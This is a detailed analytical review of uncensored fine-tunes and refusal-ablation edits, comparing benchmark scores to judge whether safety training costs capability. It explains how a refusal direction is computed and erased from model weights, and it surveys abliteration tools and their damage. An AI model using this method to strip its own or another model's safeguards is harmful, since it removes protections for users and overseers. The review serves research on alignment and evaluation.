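Hermes answers far more of the requests that other models decline, but it does worse than Qwen on nearly everything else. Excluding RefusalBench, it wins 2 of 17 comparisons in reasoning mode (MuSR and EQBench3) and 1 of 17 without reasoning (LiveCodeBench). Qwen's advantage can't be credited to its refusals, because the two companies' post-training differed in many other ways, including how it affected the length of the reasoning. The first version of Hermes 4 14B reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning on 60% of the LiveCodeBench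 problems. Teknium and colleagues trained it further to stop after 30,000 tokens, and its score rose from 28.6 to 42.5.

A comparison at 405 billion parameters is just as mixed. Cogito 405B, another company's fine-tune of Llama, scored only 15.4 on RefusalBench in reasoning mode. It beat Hermes 4 405B on MMLU (91.4 to 87.2) and IFEval (91.6 to 81.5), but lost on AIME 2024 (40.8 to 81.9).

VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* nevertheless reported the mathematics scores alongside the RefusalBench record, under a headline about a model "without content restrictions". But when Hermes 4 405B answers without reasoning, it scores only 11.4 on AIME 2024, though its weights and lack of restrictions are the same. Its high score depends on learning to reason at length from 3.5 million examples, which were made partly with the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

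### Later Hermes and Dolphin models

Later releases have mostly documented their low refusal rates and left out the official model's capability scores. Nous Research built Hermes 4.3 on a 36-billion-parameter base model from ByteDance, and its model card lists a RefusalBench score of 74.60 without reasoning. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* compares the model's capability with that of Hermes 4 70B, not with that of ByteDance's chat model. Nous trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once in the usual way and once on computers spread across the internet, and the second version did better on a set of benchmarks. Two uncensored models with the same base and dataset can therefore score differently because of how they were trained.

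Hartford's Dolphin series follows the same pattern. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* describes a model trained from the same base as the smallest Hermes 3, but the developers' evaluations are still marked "TBD". For a later model, X1 8B, Dolphin reports scores of 62.69 on MMLU and 60.81 on IFEval, and says the model answered 95.96% of about 4,500 commonly refused prompts. It gives no official model's scores for comparison.

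One recent model card does compare a fine-tune with its official counterpart, but only on refusals. Dolphin reports that its version of Trinity Nano answered 100% of the prompts and the official preview 77.11%. The same table lists Nous's RefusalBench scores for other models under the heading "% Answered". Under Nous's rules, a model that answered everything would lose points in the three reversed categories, so Dolphin probably scored its 100% differently.

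Dolphin built its largest model, X1 405B, on Ai2's Tülu 3 405B instead of Meta's chat model because it found Tülu better in conversation and equal in performance. Any advantage X1 has over Llama 3.1 Instruct could therefore come from Ai2's work. Tülu was also not an especially permissive starting point. It scores 16.27 in Dolphin's table, below Llama's 21.70, even though Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B DPO* describes its safety training as "limited".

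### Scoring higher without knowing more

A permissive model can outscore an official one that knows exactly as much. Suppose both know the answers to 80% of a benchmark's questions, but the official model refuses 5% of them, and a refusal counts as wrong. If the refusals fall equally on questions it knows and questions it doesn't, the official model scores

0.80 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76

or 76%, while the permissive model scores 80%. On a test the length of GSM8K, this 4-point gap would be statistically significant. The error bars would correctly show that the scores differ, but not why.

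Marking only the questions the model answered corrects for refusals if they are spread evenly, as they are in this example, where it gives 76/95, or 80%. In practice, refusals cluster in subjects such as medicine, chemistry and computer security, where a model may know more or less than it does elsewhere. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, raises this objection to scoring only the answered items and adds worst-case bounds. Here, with 76% correct and 5% refused, the model's true knowledge lies between 76%, if it would have got every refused question wrong, and 81%, if it would have got them all right.

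When another model grades written answers, a refusal can lower a model's score more. If GPT-4 gives a refusal 1 out of 10 where a normal answer would earn 8, eleven refusals among MT-Bench's 160 answers lower the average by about 0.5, which equals Zephyr's entire lead over Mistral-Instruct. Mistral-Instruct probably did not refuse that often, since most of the questions are ordinary, but a count of its refusals would have settled the matter.

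A fine-tune released after the official model can also benefit from newer instruction data. Nous finished collecting the Hermes 3 data in August 2024, shortly after Meta released Llama 3.1. For Hermes 4, Nous could use reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which did not exist when Meta trained its Instruct models.

The prompt format also affects scores. Chat models are trained with particular markers around each turn of a conversation, and they may give worse answers if a tester omits the markers or uses the wrong ones. Even the official 8B Llama has two GSM8K scores, 84.5 and 76.95, which users discussed in *GSM8K Evaluation Result*. The gap is larger for Hermes 3 8B on IFEval, where Nous measured 62.25 and leaderboard-pr-bot posted 34.88 from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's score may be lower because its test didn't use the format Hermes was trained on.

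That one score accounts for most of the gap between two uncensored models on the leaderboard. Dolphin 3.0 8B averages 24.97 over six benchmarks, and Hermes 3 8B averages 20.28. Hermes is ahead on four of the six, but Dolphin leads overall because of its 76.21 on IFEval. With Nous's own IFEval figure in place of the leaderboard's, Hermes would average 24.84, nearly level with Dolphin.

### Leaderboards for uncensored models

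Users who want an uncensored model often consult the Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard. DontPlanToEnd, a Hugging Face user, maintains it and was still updating it in 2026. Its questions are secret so that developers can't train on them. Olga's *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer* describes two main scores, UGI, which measures a model's knowledge of "uncensored information", and W/10, which measures its willingness to engage with controversial topics.

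The UGI, W/10 and I/10 scores overlap. In *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, Hampetiudo asked for a ranking that combined all three. The reply was that W/10 and I/10 already came from subsets of the UGI questions, chosen because they best ranked willingness and intelligence respectively. A model can therefore rise in the UGI ranking by knowing more or by refusing less. This is reasonable for somebody choosing a model to answer sensitive questions, since they can't use knowledge that the model withholds. But it makes the ranking unsuitable for measuring an alignment tax, because removing the refusals would raise the score even if the model had learned nothing.

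Another user's ranking gives willingness still more weight. darkc0de, in *UGI Index*, combines the leaderboard's scores as

UGI Index = (3 × UGI + 2 × NatInt + Writing) × W/10

where NatInt stands for "natural intelligence" and W/10 is the willingness score. Take a model with 50 on each of the first three scores and a willingness of 5. Its index is 300 × 5, or 1,500. A model with only 40 on each but a willingness of 9 gets 240 × 9, or 2,160, and ranks well above it despite being worse on every measure of ability.

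The UGI leaderboard's maintainer recognized the problem with the intelligence score, I/10. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer planned to add more questions unrelated to censorship, so that I/10 would rank "raw intelligence" more accurately, and to test each model's willingness with and without an instruction to be uncensored.

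## The refusal direction: the 2024 experiment on 13 chat models

Refusal ablation involves no training on new conversations, unlike the fine-tuning behind Zephyr, Hermes and Dolphin. It comes from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models. In each, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal, and they could erase it with little effect on most benchmark scores.

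The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and belonged to five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Qwen and Yi had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on example answers, and Gemma and Llama had learned through preference training. The result held for both groups, so it doesn't depend on one kind of safety training.

### A direction as a difference of averages

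A model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers update one after another. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to concepts, and earlier studies had found directions for humor, sentiment and truth.

For refusal, Arditi and colleagues took a model's average activation on harmful instructions and subtracted its average on harmless ones:

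r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which points the same way and has length 1. Refusal ablation then replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The dot product x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. The formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x and leaves the part of x at right angles to r̂ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues proved that a permanent change to the weights can have the same effect, so their measurements apply to both methods.

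### Erasing refusal and producing it

The chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but far fewer after the refusal direction was erased. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. A second model, which checked the replies for harmful content, rated 97% of them safe before the edit and 15% after.

A reply can be safe without being a refusal, which explains why the last two figures differ. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round. When asked for a bomb tutorial, an edited Gemma 7B answered with baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, the ingredients of a bath bomb. Erasing refusal makes a model more willing to answer but doesn't give it new knowledge.

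Adding r to the activations while the models read 100 harmless instructions made them start refusing those too. When asked for a list of present continuous verbs, Gemma 7B replied that providing one would be "illegal and unethical". Erasing a direction might stop refusals only by breaking something they depend on, but because adding r also produces refusals, r is much more likely to be part of the mechanism. Llama 3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked after r was erased, so the edit had not just blocked certain phrases.

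Some safety behavior survived the edit. Llama 2 normally runs with a system prompt, an instruction at the start of each conversation, that tells it to avoid harmful content. In another test, the edited 70B model complied with 4.4% of harmful requests with that prompt and 62.9% without it. The edited Qwen models complied with most requests with or without a system prompt.

Later papers described more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, from refusing to write hate speech to pointing out that a question is incomplete. Each had its own direction, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 to the others, where 1 means the same direction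 and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of these directions made models refuse more in much the same way. But with the safety direction erased, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Refusal ablation is thus more selective than Hartford's filter for WizardLM, which deleted an example in which the assistant asked for a missing text.

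### The capability tests

Arditi and colleagues ran each official model and its edited version on six benchmarks. Each cell in the table shows the official model's score, then the change after the edit. TinyHellaSwag is a shortened version of HellaSwag.

| Model | MMLU | TinyHellaSwag | ARC | WinoGrande | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 43.1 (−0.1) | 49.3 (−1.1) | 38.7 (−1.1) | 59.0 (+0.6) | 30.0 (−0.3) | 41.7 (−4.6) |
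| Qwen 7B | 56.8 (−2.0) | 73.1 (+3.2) | 51.7 (+0.3) | 72.5 (−0.5) | 48.1 (−6.3) | 51.6 (−3.7) |
| Qwen 14B | 65.9 (+0.2) | 79.5 (−2.2) | 61.3 (−1.0) | 74.7 (+0.1) | 60.3 (−1.0) | 52.9 (−2.5) |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 (−0.7) | 85.3 (+1.2) | 67.6 (−0.4) | 80.8 (−0.1) | 75.5 (+0.8) | 56.4 (−1.4) |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 (−0.6) | 76.8 (+1.3) | 57.4 (−0.8) | 72.2 (+0.7) | 40.6 (−1.6) | 50.1 (−5.9) |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 (−1.4) | 84.6 (−1.0) | 64.9 (+0.7) | 80.2 (−1.3) | 65.0 (+0.5) | 55.4 (−3.5) |
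| Gemma 2B | 36.9 (−0.1) | 55.2 (+1.9) | 43.3 (−0.3) | 61.5 (−1.0) | 11.1 (−0.3) | 45.8 (−5.4) |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 (+0.1) | 44.9 (+1.6) | 51.5 (+0.2) | 66.5 (+0.1) | 32.0 (−0.7) | 47.1 (−2.4) |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 (−0.7) | 77.6 (−0.8) | 53.7 (−0.7) | 72.6 (−0.9) | 23.1 (−0.4) | 45.3 (−3.7) |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.6 (0.0) | 83.2 (−0.9) | 60.3 (+0.1) | 74.3 (−0.9) | 35.6 (−0.3) | 44.0 (−1.4) |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 (+0.1) | 84.8 (0.0) | 65.4 (−0.2) | 80.2 (−0.5) | 53.0 (+1.5) | 52.8 (−1.0) |
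| Llama 3 8B | 65.8 (−0.8) | 82.1 (−2.5) | 62.4 (−0.1) | 75.5 (+0.4) | 75.9 (−1.6) | 51.7 (−3.4) |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 (−0.1) | 86.1 (−0.7) | 71.8 (−0.3) | 83.6 (−0.2) | 91.2 (−0.4) | 61.8 (−2.3) |

Excluding TruthfulQA, the edited models lost an average of 0.4 points. Arditi and colleagues reasonably describe most of the individual differences as indistinguishable from noise, but the edited model scored lower in 43 of these 65 comparisons and higher in only 20. If the edit had no effect, rises and falls should be about equally common. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since each edited model appears in five of them, but the edit probably lowered scores by a few tenths of a point.

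Two models lost more. Qwen 7B dropped 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, and Yi 34B dropped 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. All four losses are statistically significant. Qwen 14B and 72B had no comparable loss on GSM8K, so the drop there was evidently specific to the 7B model or its edit.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. Only Yi 6B and Gemma 2B lost more than the roughly 4.8 points needed for a significant difference between two independent scores. But if rises and falls were equally likely, all 13 scores would fall only about once in 8,000 tries. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

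These were the first systematic figures for refusal ablation, but none of the six benchmarks tests programming or long written answers. Arditi and colleagues also left out the models' usual chat markers to match the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how well the edited models predicted text, using a loss that is lower when predictions are better. On ordinary web text, the loss rose slightly in seven models and fell slightly in six, never changing by more than 0.03. On text that the official models had written, it rose in all 13. Each official model had written its text by choosing its most probable word at every step, so almost any change to the model would make its predictions of that text worse. The rise therefore shows that the edited models differ from the official ones, but not that they are less capable.

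### How erasing a direction can cause damage

A two-dimensional example shows why some edits do more damage than others. Suppose an activation is x = (3, 4), where the first coordinate carries the refusal signal and the second carries useful content, such as a step in a calculation. If r̂ = (1, 0), the direction contains nothing but refusal. The dot product is 3, and the edit gives

x′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

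The refusal signal is gone and the useful content is intact.

Now suppose that the harmful and harmless prompts also differed in some other way, perhaps because more of the harmful ones asked for code. The difference of averages would pick this up as well, giving a contaminated direction such as r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The dot product is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, and

x′ = (3, 4) − 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.84, 1.12)

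The useful content has shrunk from 4 to 1.12, a loss of 72%.

Benchmark questions are mostly harmless, so an activation with no refusal signal, x = (0, 4), represents them better. The clean edit leaves it unchanged, which may be why most scores in the table barely moved. The contaminated edit turns it into (−1.92, 2.56), so the model loses 36% of the useful content on a question it would never have refused. The loss on such questions grows with the square of the useful component in r̂, so a component of 0.1 instead of 0.6 would reduce it to 1%.

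In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) traced much of the apparent damage from ablation to this kind of contamination. In one Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using a cleaner direction reduced the KL divergence from the official model from 2.088 to 0.044. KL divergence measures how far the next-word probabilities have moved, and zero means they are identical. Neither the original edit nor the cleaner one left any refusals.

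The damage also depends on the kind of edit. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 3 8B in three ways: erasing the direction, subtracting r from the activations, and fine-tuning the model on harmful answers.

| Llama 3 8B | Replies with a refusal phrase | Loss on web text | Loss on the official model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official model | 95% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Direction erased | 1% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
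| Direction subtracted | 1% | 2.469 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned | 0% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

Subtraction did the most damage because it moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it contains a refusal signal. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting (3, 0) turns the harmful (3, 4) into (0, 4), just as erasing does. But it also turns the harmless (0, 4) into (−3, 4), which is unlike the activations the model normally produces. All three methods nearly eliminated refusals, but the resulting models predict text differently. So at least part of any change in a stripped model's scores must come from the removal method, not from the absence of refusals.

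### What a nearly free edit is evidence of

The small losses are good evidence that these models store refusal largely along a direction they hardly use when answering benchmark questions, so an edit can remove it without disturbing much else. The results also count against one possible form of alignment tax, in which the refusal mechanism interferes with answering ordinary questions, for instance by making the model hedge in the middle of a calculation. If that were happening, erasing the mechanism should have raised the scores, but no benchmark showed a consistent gain.

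But safety training could have lowered a model's capability in ways that the edit doesn't reverse. Suppose a model would have scored 70 on GSM8K without safety training, and the training lowered its score to 65 by overwriting some of what it had learned about arithmetic. Refusal ablation removes the refusals but doesn't restore the lost arithmetic, so the stripped model also scores 65. If the model would have scored 65 even without safety training, the official and stripped models would still both score 65. Comparing the two scores therefore can't distinguish a tax of 5 points from a tax of zero.

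Cristofano sees the low drift of the cleaner edits as a challenge to the view that safety alignment inevitably reduces capability. The low drift does show that damage from a crude edit is not evidence of such a reduction. But a perfectly clean edit would leave the model's abilities exactly as post-training left them, including any losses, so the closer an edited model is to the official one, the less we can learn from it about what the official model lost.

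*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) provides direct evidence that post-training changes much more than the refusal direction. Nakamura compared the activations of three base models with those of their chat versions on harmful prompts. The cosine similarity between the largest shift and the refusal direction was only 0.18–0.39, and the same shift appeared on harmless prompts. After Nakamura subtracted the average shift on harmless prompts, the similarity rose to 0.50–0.86. Refusal ablation leaves in place most of the shift common to harmful and harmless prompts. Some of that common shift must come from learning to follow instructions, and the comparison cannot show how much, if any, comes from safety training.

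The edit may also remove something that safety training never added. Arditi and colleagues found that, in four base models, the refusal direction from the matching chat model already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, although base models don't refuse. Safety training apparently repurposed an existing representation. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. If so, the same model trained without safety data would still have a representation that the stripped model has lost.

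Some researchers nevertheless use ablated models as stand-ins for models without safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used them to measure how much safety training reduces the helpfulness of a model's answers in different languages. They argue that ablation is the best available substitute because base models converse badly, developers rarely release models trained only to be helpful, and fine-tuning would add the effects of new data. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) makes a similar comparison for computer-security tasks but cautions that its pair of models is not "a perfectly isolated causal alignment intervention".

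Yoon and colleagues also tested the substitution by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model twice, with and without safety data. Another model judged the answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. In English, the version without safety data had a win rate of 57.9% against the safety-trained one, close to the 57.4% that an ablated Qwen3 32B had against its official model. In Chinese, the version without safety data had a win rate of 41.5%, while the ablated model had 55.6%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to the large amount of Chinese in the official model's alignment training, but they could not test this directly because the official recipe is not public.

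## Benchmark scores of models after refusal ablation

Arditi and colleagues edited their 13 models in one main way and did not test them on programming. Later researchers used several tools to edit the same official model, added coding tests and measured how much each edit changed the model's predictions. Their results help separate the damage done by a particular edit from any effect of losing refusals.

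### Three edits of the same model

In 2025 Young compared abliteration tools on official chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For three of them, Young tested the official version and copies edited with three tools. One tool automatically searches many versions of the edit for one that leaves few refusals and changes little else. The other two each make a single edit with default settings.

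| Model | Benchmark | Official | Search-based tool | Single-edit tool A | Single-edit tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | MMLU | 49.44 | 48.95 | 49.05 | 49.43 |
| | GSM8K | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
| | HellaSwag | 77.84 | 77.62 | 77.99 | 77.69 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59.74 | 59.46 | 58.98 | 59.42 |
| | GSM8K | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| | HellaSwag | 83.28 | 83.36 | 83.12 | 83.35 |
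| Yi-1.5 9B | MMLU | 68.02 | 66.46 | 67.33 | 67.99 |
| | GSM8K | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |
| | HellaSwag | 78.62 | 77.08 | 77.87 | 78.46 |

Scores fell in 23 of the 27 comparisons, but 19 of those losses were smaller than one point. Yi, however, lost 18.8 points on GSM8K after the search-based edit, about ten times the standard error of the difference. Its GSM8K score rose by 1.5 points with one of the other two tools and fell by 0.4 with the other, and neither change is distinguishable from noise.

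The 20-point gap between the best and worst copies must come from the edits, not from safety training. All three copies came from the same official Yi model, so any capability that model had lost to safety training was lost equally in each copy.

Young suggests that the circuits for refusal may overlap with those for mathematics. If removing refusals from Yi necessarily impaired its arithmetic, however, all three tools should have lowered its score, and not all of them did. But Young counted the remaining refusals only for the search-based tool, so the other two may have preserved Yi's arithmetic by removing fewer refusals. The Mistral results weaken this objection, because the search-based tool left fewer refusals in Mistral than in Yi and lowered Mistral's GSM8K score by only 0.15 points. A thorough edit therefore need not harm arithmetic, although the overlap could still be specific to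 Yi.

A contaminated direction would explain the results more simply, since a tool that found a cleaner direction or edited different layers would have done less harm. The edit caused the loss either way, but some of the loss may be in how the models formatted their answers, because Young's scoring accepted GSM8K answers only in a strict format.

Young made each edited model only once. Another run of the search might have found an edit that damaged Yi less, so the result is better evidence about that one copy than about the tool.

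### Forty-two edited models

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited ten official models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied four kinds of edit to every model and a fifth to the two smallest, producing 42 edited models. Most of the edits erase one or more directions, but one kind uses optimization to fit a broader change to the weights.

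Young tested the models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode switched off. Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, are sets of short programming tasks. The change in a model's average score across the five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. The table summarizes the 42 changes on each benchmark, with averages calculated from Young's scores.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain | Models lower / higher |
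|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | −0.6 | −4.7 | +2.5 | 31 / 8 |
| GSM8K | 500 | −0.2 | −4.0 | +1.2 | 23 / 17 |
| IFEval | 541 | −0.2 | −3.7 | +2.2 | 19 / 19 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.3 | −6.7 | +4.9 | 20 / 17 |
| MBPP | 500 | −1.3 | −13.2 | +1.6 | 32 / 7 |

The average change across all comparisons is −0.5 points, close to the 0.4-point loss in the 2024 experiment. Young treats individual differences of one or two points as noise, which is reasonable, but losses clearly outnumber gains on MMLU-Pro and MBPP. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because the 42 edited models share only ten official scores. If an official model scored high on a test by chance, all of its edited copies would appear to have declined.

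The kind of edit affected scores here too. On the same ten official models, the edits that erase directions lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points, and the broader optimized edit lowered them by 1.2.

The worst losses were on programming. One edit lowered the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 44.0% to 30.8% on MBPP, while another left its score unchanged. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 fell from 71.4% to 63.0% after one edit and lost between 1.4 and 4.2 points after the others. A difference of about 6 points is statistically significant on this test, so both of the large losses are significant. As with Yi, the size of the loss varied widely between edited copies of the same model.

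A still larger loss occurred outside the 42. Some models, including Gemma 4, rescale the output of each component, which an ordinary edit does not account for. Young made four additional models with an edit corrected for the rescaling. The corrected edit lowered Gemma 4's HumanEval score by 53.0 points, from 92.7% to about 40%, and its MBPP score by 33.6. OLMo 2 fell by 13.4 points on HumanEval and 19.2 on MBPP. The other two models, Gemma 2 and Olmo 3.1, showed no significant difference on any benchmark. A different edit of Gemma 4 had lowered its HumanEval score by only 1.8 points, so the corrected edit's result does not show that a model needs its refusals to write code.

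Many of the 42 models still refused a substantial share of harmful requests, so their small losses could mean that the edits were too limited to damage the models' capabilities. Young also ran the same tests on eight edited models that other people had published, all based on official models from the study. Four of the eight refused less than the best of Young's own versions, and their average scores were only 0.15 to 0.94 points below the official models'. Refusal could therefore be removed more completely with similarly small losses. These four may not be typical, since people are more likely to publish an edited model that works well.

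### KL divergence as a measure of damage

Benchmarks take hours to run, so people who edit models often judge the damage by KL divergence instead. They give the official and the edited model a set of harmless prompts and compare the probabilities of the first token of the reply. If P(i) is the official model's probability for token i and Q(i) is the edited model's, the divergence is

KL = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

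Suppose an official model begins a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "The" 40% of the time, and the edited model begins with each word half the time. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. In 2025 Young described values below 0.1 as "excellent preservation" and values above 1.0 as a significant shift.

The scores from that study already gave reason to doubt that low divergence means preserved capability. After the search-based edit, DeepSeek had a divergence of 0.043, the lowest of the eight models measured, and Young cited this as a sign that the edit had preserved its capabilities very well. But DeepSeek lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, a statistically significant drop. Mistral's divergence was about seven times as large, at 0.317, yet its GSM8K score barely changed.

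In the 2026 study, Young tested whether first-token divergence tracks benchmark loss by ranking 56 edited models on divergence and on average change across the five benchmarks. The 56 were the 42 main models, the four with the corrected edit and ten repeat runs. The correlation between the rankings was −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24), where −1 would mean that more divergence always went with a larger loss and 0 means no relation.

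A measure based on whole answers did better. Young took the official model's own answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less probable each token became after the edit:

D = average of [ ln p(official) − ln p(edited) ] over all tokens in the answers

Among the 42 main models, D ranged from 0.004 to 0.279. At 0.279, the edited model typically gives each token about 76% of the probability that the official model gave it. D and the change in benchmark scores had a correlation of −0.48, with an interval from −0.66 to −0.24, so models whose token probabilities had changed more over whole answers tended to lose more on the benchmarks.

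The first-token measure misses anything that goes wrong after the opening word. A solution to a programming task may run to hundreds of tokens, and an edited model can begin it just as the official model would and then make a mistake in the tenth line. Three edited versions of Gemma 4 31B show how far the measures can disagree:

| Edit | First-token KL | Whole-answer D | HumanEval change | Average change |
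|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction erased | 0.069 | 0.007 | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| Same, corrected for rescaling | 0.061 | 0.128 | −53.0 | −21.4 |
| Broader optimized edit | 0.085 | 0.279 | −6.7 | −2.2 |

The badly damaged model in the second row has the lowest first-token divergence of the three, so it appears to be the best preserved. The whole-answer measure separates it clearly from the model in the first row but still ranks the last two in the wrong order, since the optimized edit had twice the damaged model's divergence and a tenth of its benchmark loss. D increases with every change in wording, including changes that don't make the model less able. The published edits that Young tested had also diverged more from their official models than Young's best versions had, without losing much on the benchmarks.

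Low first-token divergence does not guarantee that a model keeps its benchmark scores. Young selected only edits with a divergence of 0.1 or less, yet the two largest average losses among them were 21.4 and 8.1 points. The measure may still identify much larger changes, but the study cannot show whether it does because it excluded edits above that limit.

### Erasing a random direction

When a model scores a few points lower after refusal ablation, the drop may be unrelated to the loss of refusals, because any change to the weights might have had the same effect. Researchers can test this by ablating a randomly chosen direction and checking whether the scores fall as much.

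In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) erased the refusal direction to see whether models depend on it to notice that somebody else wrote the opening of their previous answer. To check that the edit had not made the models less capable, they gave 1,000 MMLU questions to each official model, to a copy with the refusal direction erased and, as a control, to a copy with a random direction erased.

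| Model | Official score | Change without the refusal direction | Change without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Five of the models' scores barely changed under either edit. Removing the refusal direction lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 2.1 points, while removing a random direction did not lower it. If the loss is real, it came from removing something in the refusal direction that helped the model answer the questions, not from editing the weights as such. That could be refusal itself or useful content that the estimated direction included by accident, and the control does not distinguish between these.

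The loss of 2.1 points, or 21 questions out of 1,000, may also be noise. By the rule of thumb for paired scores, a difference would need to reach about 2.7 points to rule that out, though a smaller one could be enough for two versions this similar. A 2.1-point loss would be enough if one version was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 115 questions, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report that number.

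Changes in the test itself can shift scores by much more than this. For another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave the same official models a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions. Qwen3 32B scored 77.2% instead of 74.7%, which is within sampling error, but Qwen3 14B scored 75.6% instead of 64.8%, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain. In both experiments, the models had only four tokens to answer, and the script took the first A, B, C or D it found. A model that opens with a phrase can therefore lose marks on questions it could otherwise answer correctly, so formatting is one possible cause of the gap.

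Erasing a random direction is a weak control because it removes very little of an activation. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/d of an activation's squared length, or about 0.02% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The refusal direction probably contains more, since researchers pick it because activations differ along it. A closer match would be the direction that separates activations on two sets of harmless prompts, such as questions about cooking and questions about history. Erasing that direction would show how much benchmark scores change when the model loses an ordinary distinction.

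Erasing random directions changed other behavior. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much more often a model said it had meant an answer when it had written the whole answer normally than when someone else had written the opening. Random erasure reduced this difference from 27.6 percentage points to an average of 10.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, and also reduced it in three of the other four models they tested this way. MMLU scores moved by at most 0.6 points under the random edit, so a steady MMLU score does not show that an edit left a model's other behavior unchanged.

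The random-direction control would be more informative for a model with a large loss, such as Yi, which lost 19 points on GSM8K when the search-based tool erased its refusal direction. If erasing a random direction with the same tool lowered Yi's score as much, the loss would not be specific to the refusal direction.

### Unfinished answers

Reasoning models can also fail by never reaching an answer. They work through a problem at length before answering, and an edited model may repeat the same steps until it hits its length limit. Benchmarks usually count an empty answer as wrong, so the score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unfinished ones.

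Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a hobbyist comparison, reports the two separately. It covers Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and twelve published modified versions. Ten have edited weights, and two use adapters, which are small sets of additional trained weights loaded with the official model. The versions are listed below in order of KL divergence from the official model. The GSM8K columns give the ordinary score, the share of problems left unanswered and the score on the answered problems alone.

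| KL divergence | GSM8K, all problems | Unanswered | GSM8K, answered only | MMLU-Pro change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official model | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% | – |
| 0.049 (adapter) | 81.1% | 8.6% | 88.7% | −0.1 |
| 0.064 | 81.3% | 8.0% | 88.3% | −0.2 |
| 0.087 | 81.3% | 8.6% | 89.0% | −2.0 |
| 0.090 | 81.0% | 7.7% | 87.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.151 (adapter) | 81.5% | 8.3% | 88.9% | −1.8 |
| 0.182 | 83.0% | 8.3% | 90.6% | −6.2 |
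| 0.193 | 80.6% | 8.3% | 87.9% | −0.2 |
| 0.242 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% | −4.9 |
| 0.282 | 83.4% | 6.9% | 89.6% | −1.3 |
| 0.532 | 68.1% | 21.2% | 86.4% | −10.8 |
| 0.843 | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% | −5.6 |
| 2.279 | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% | −22.4 |

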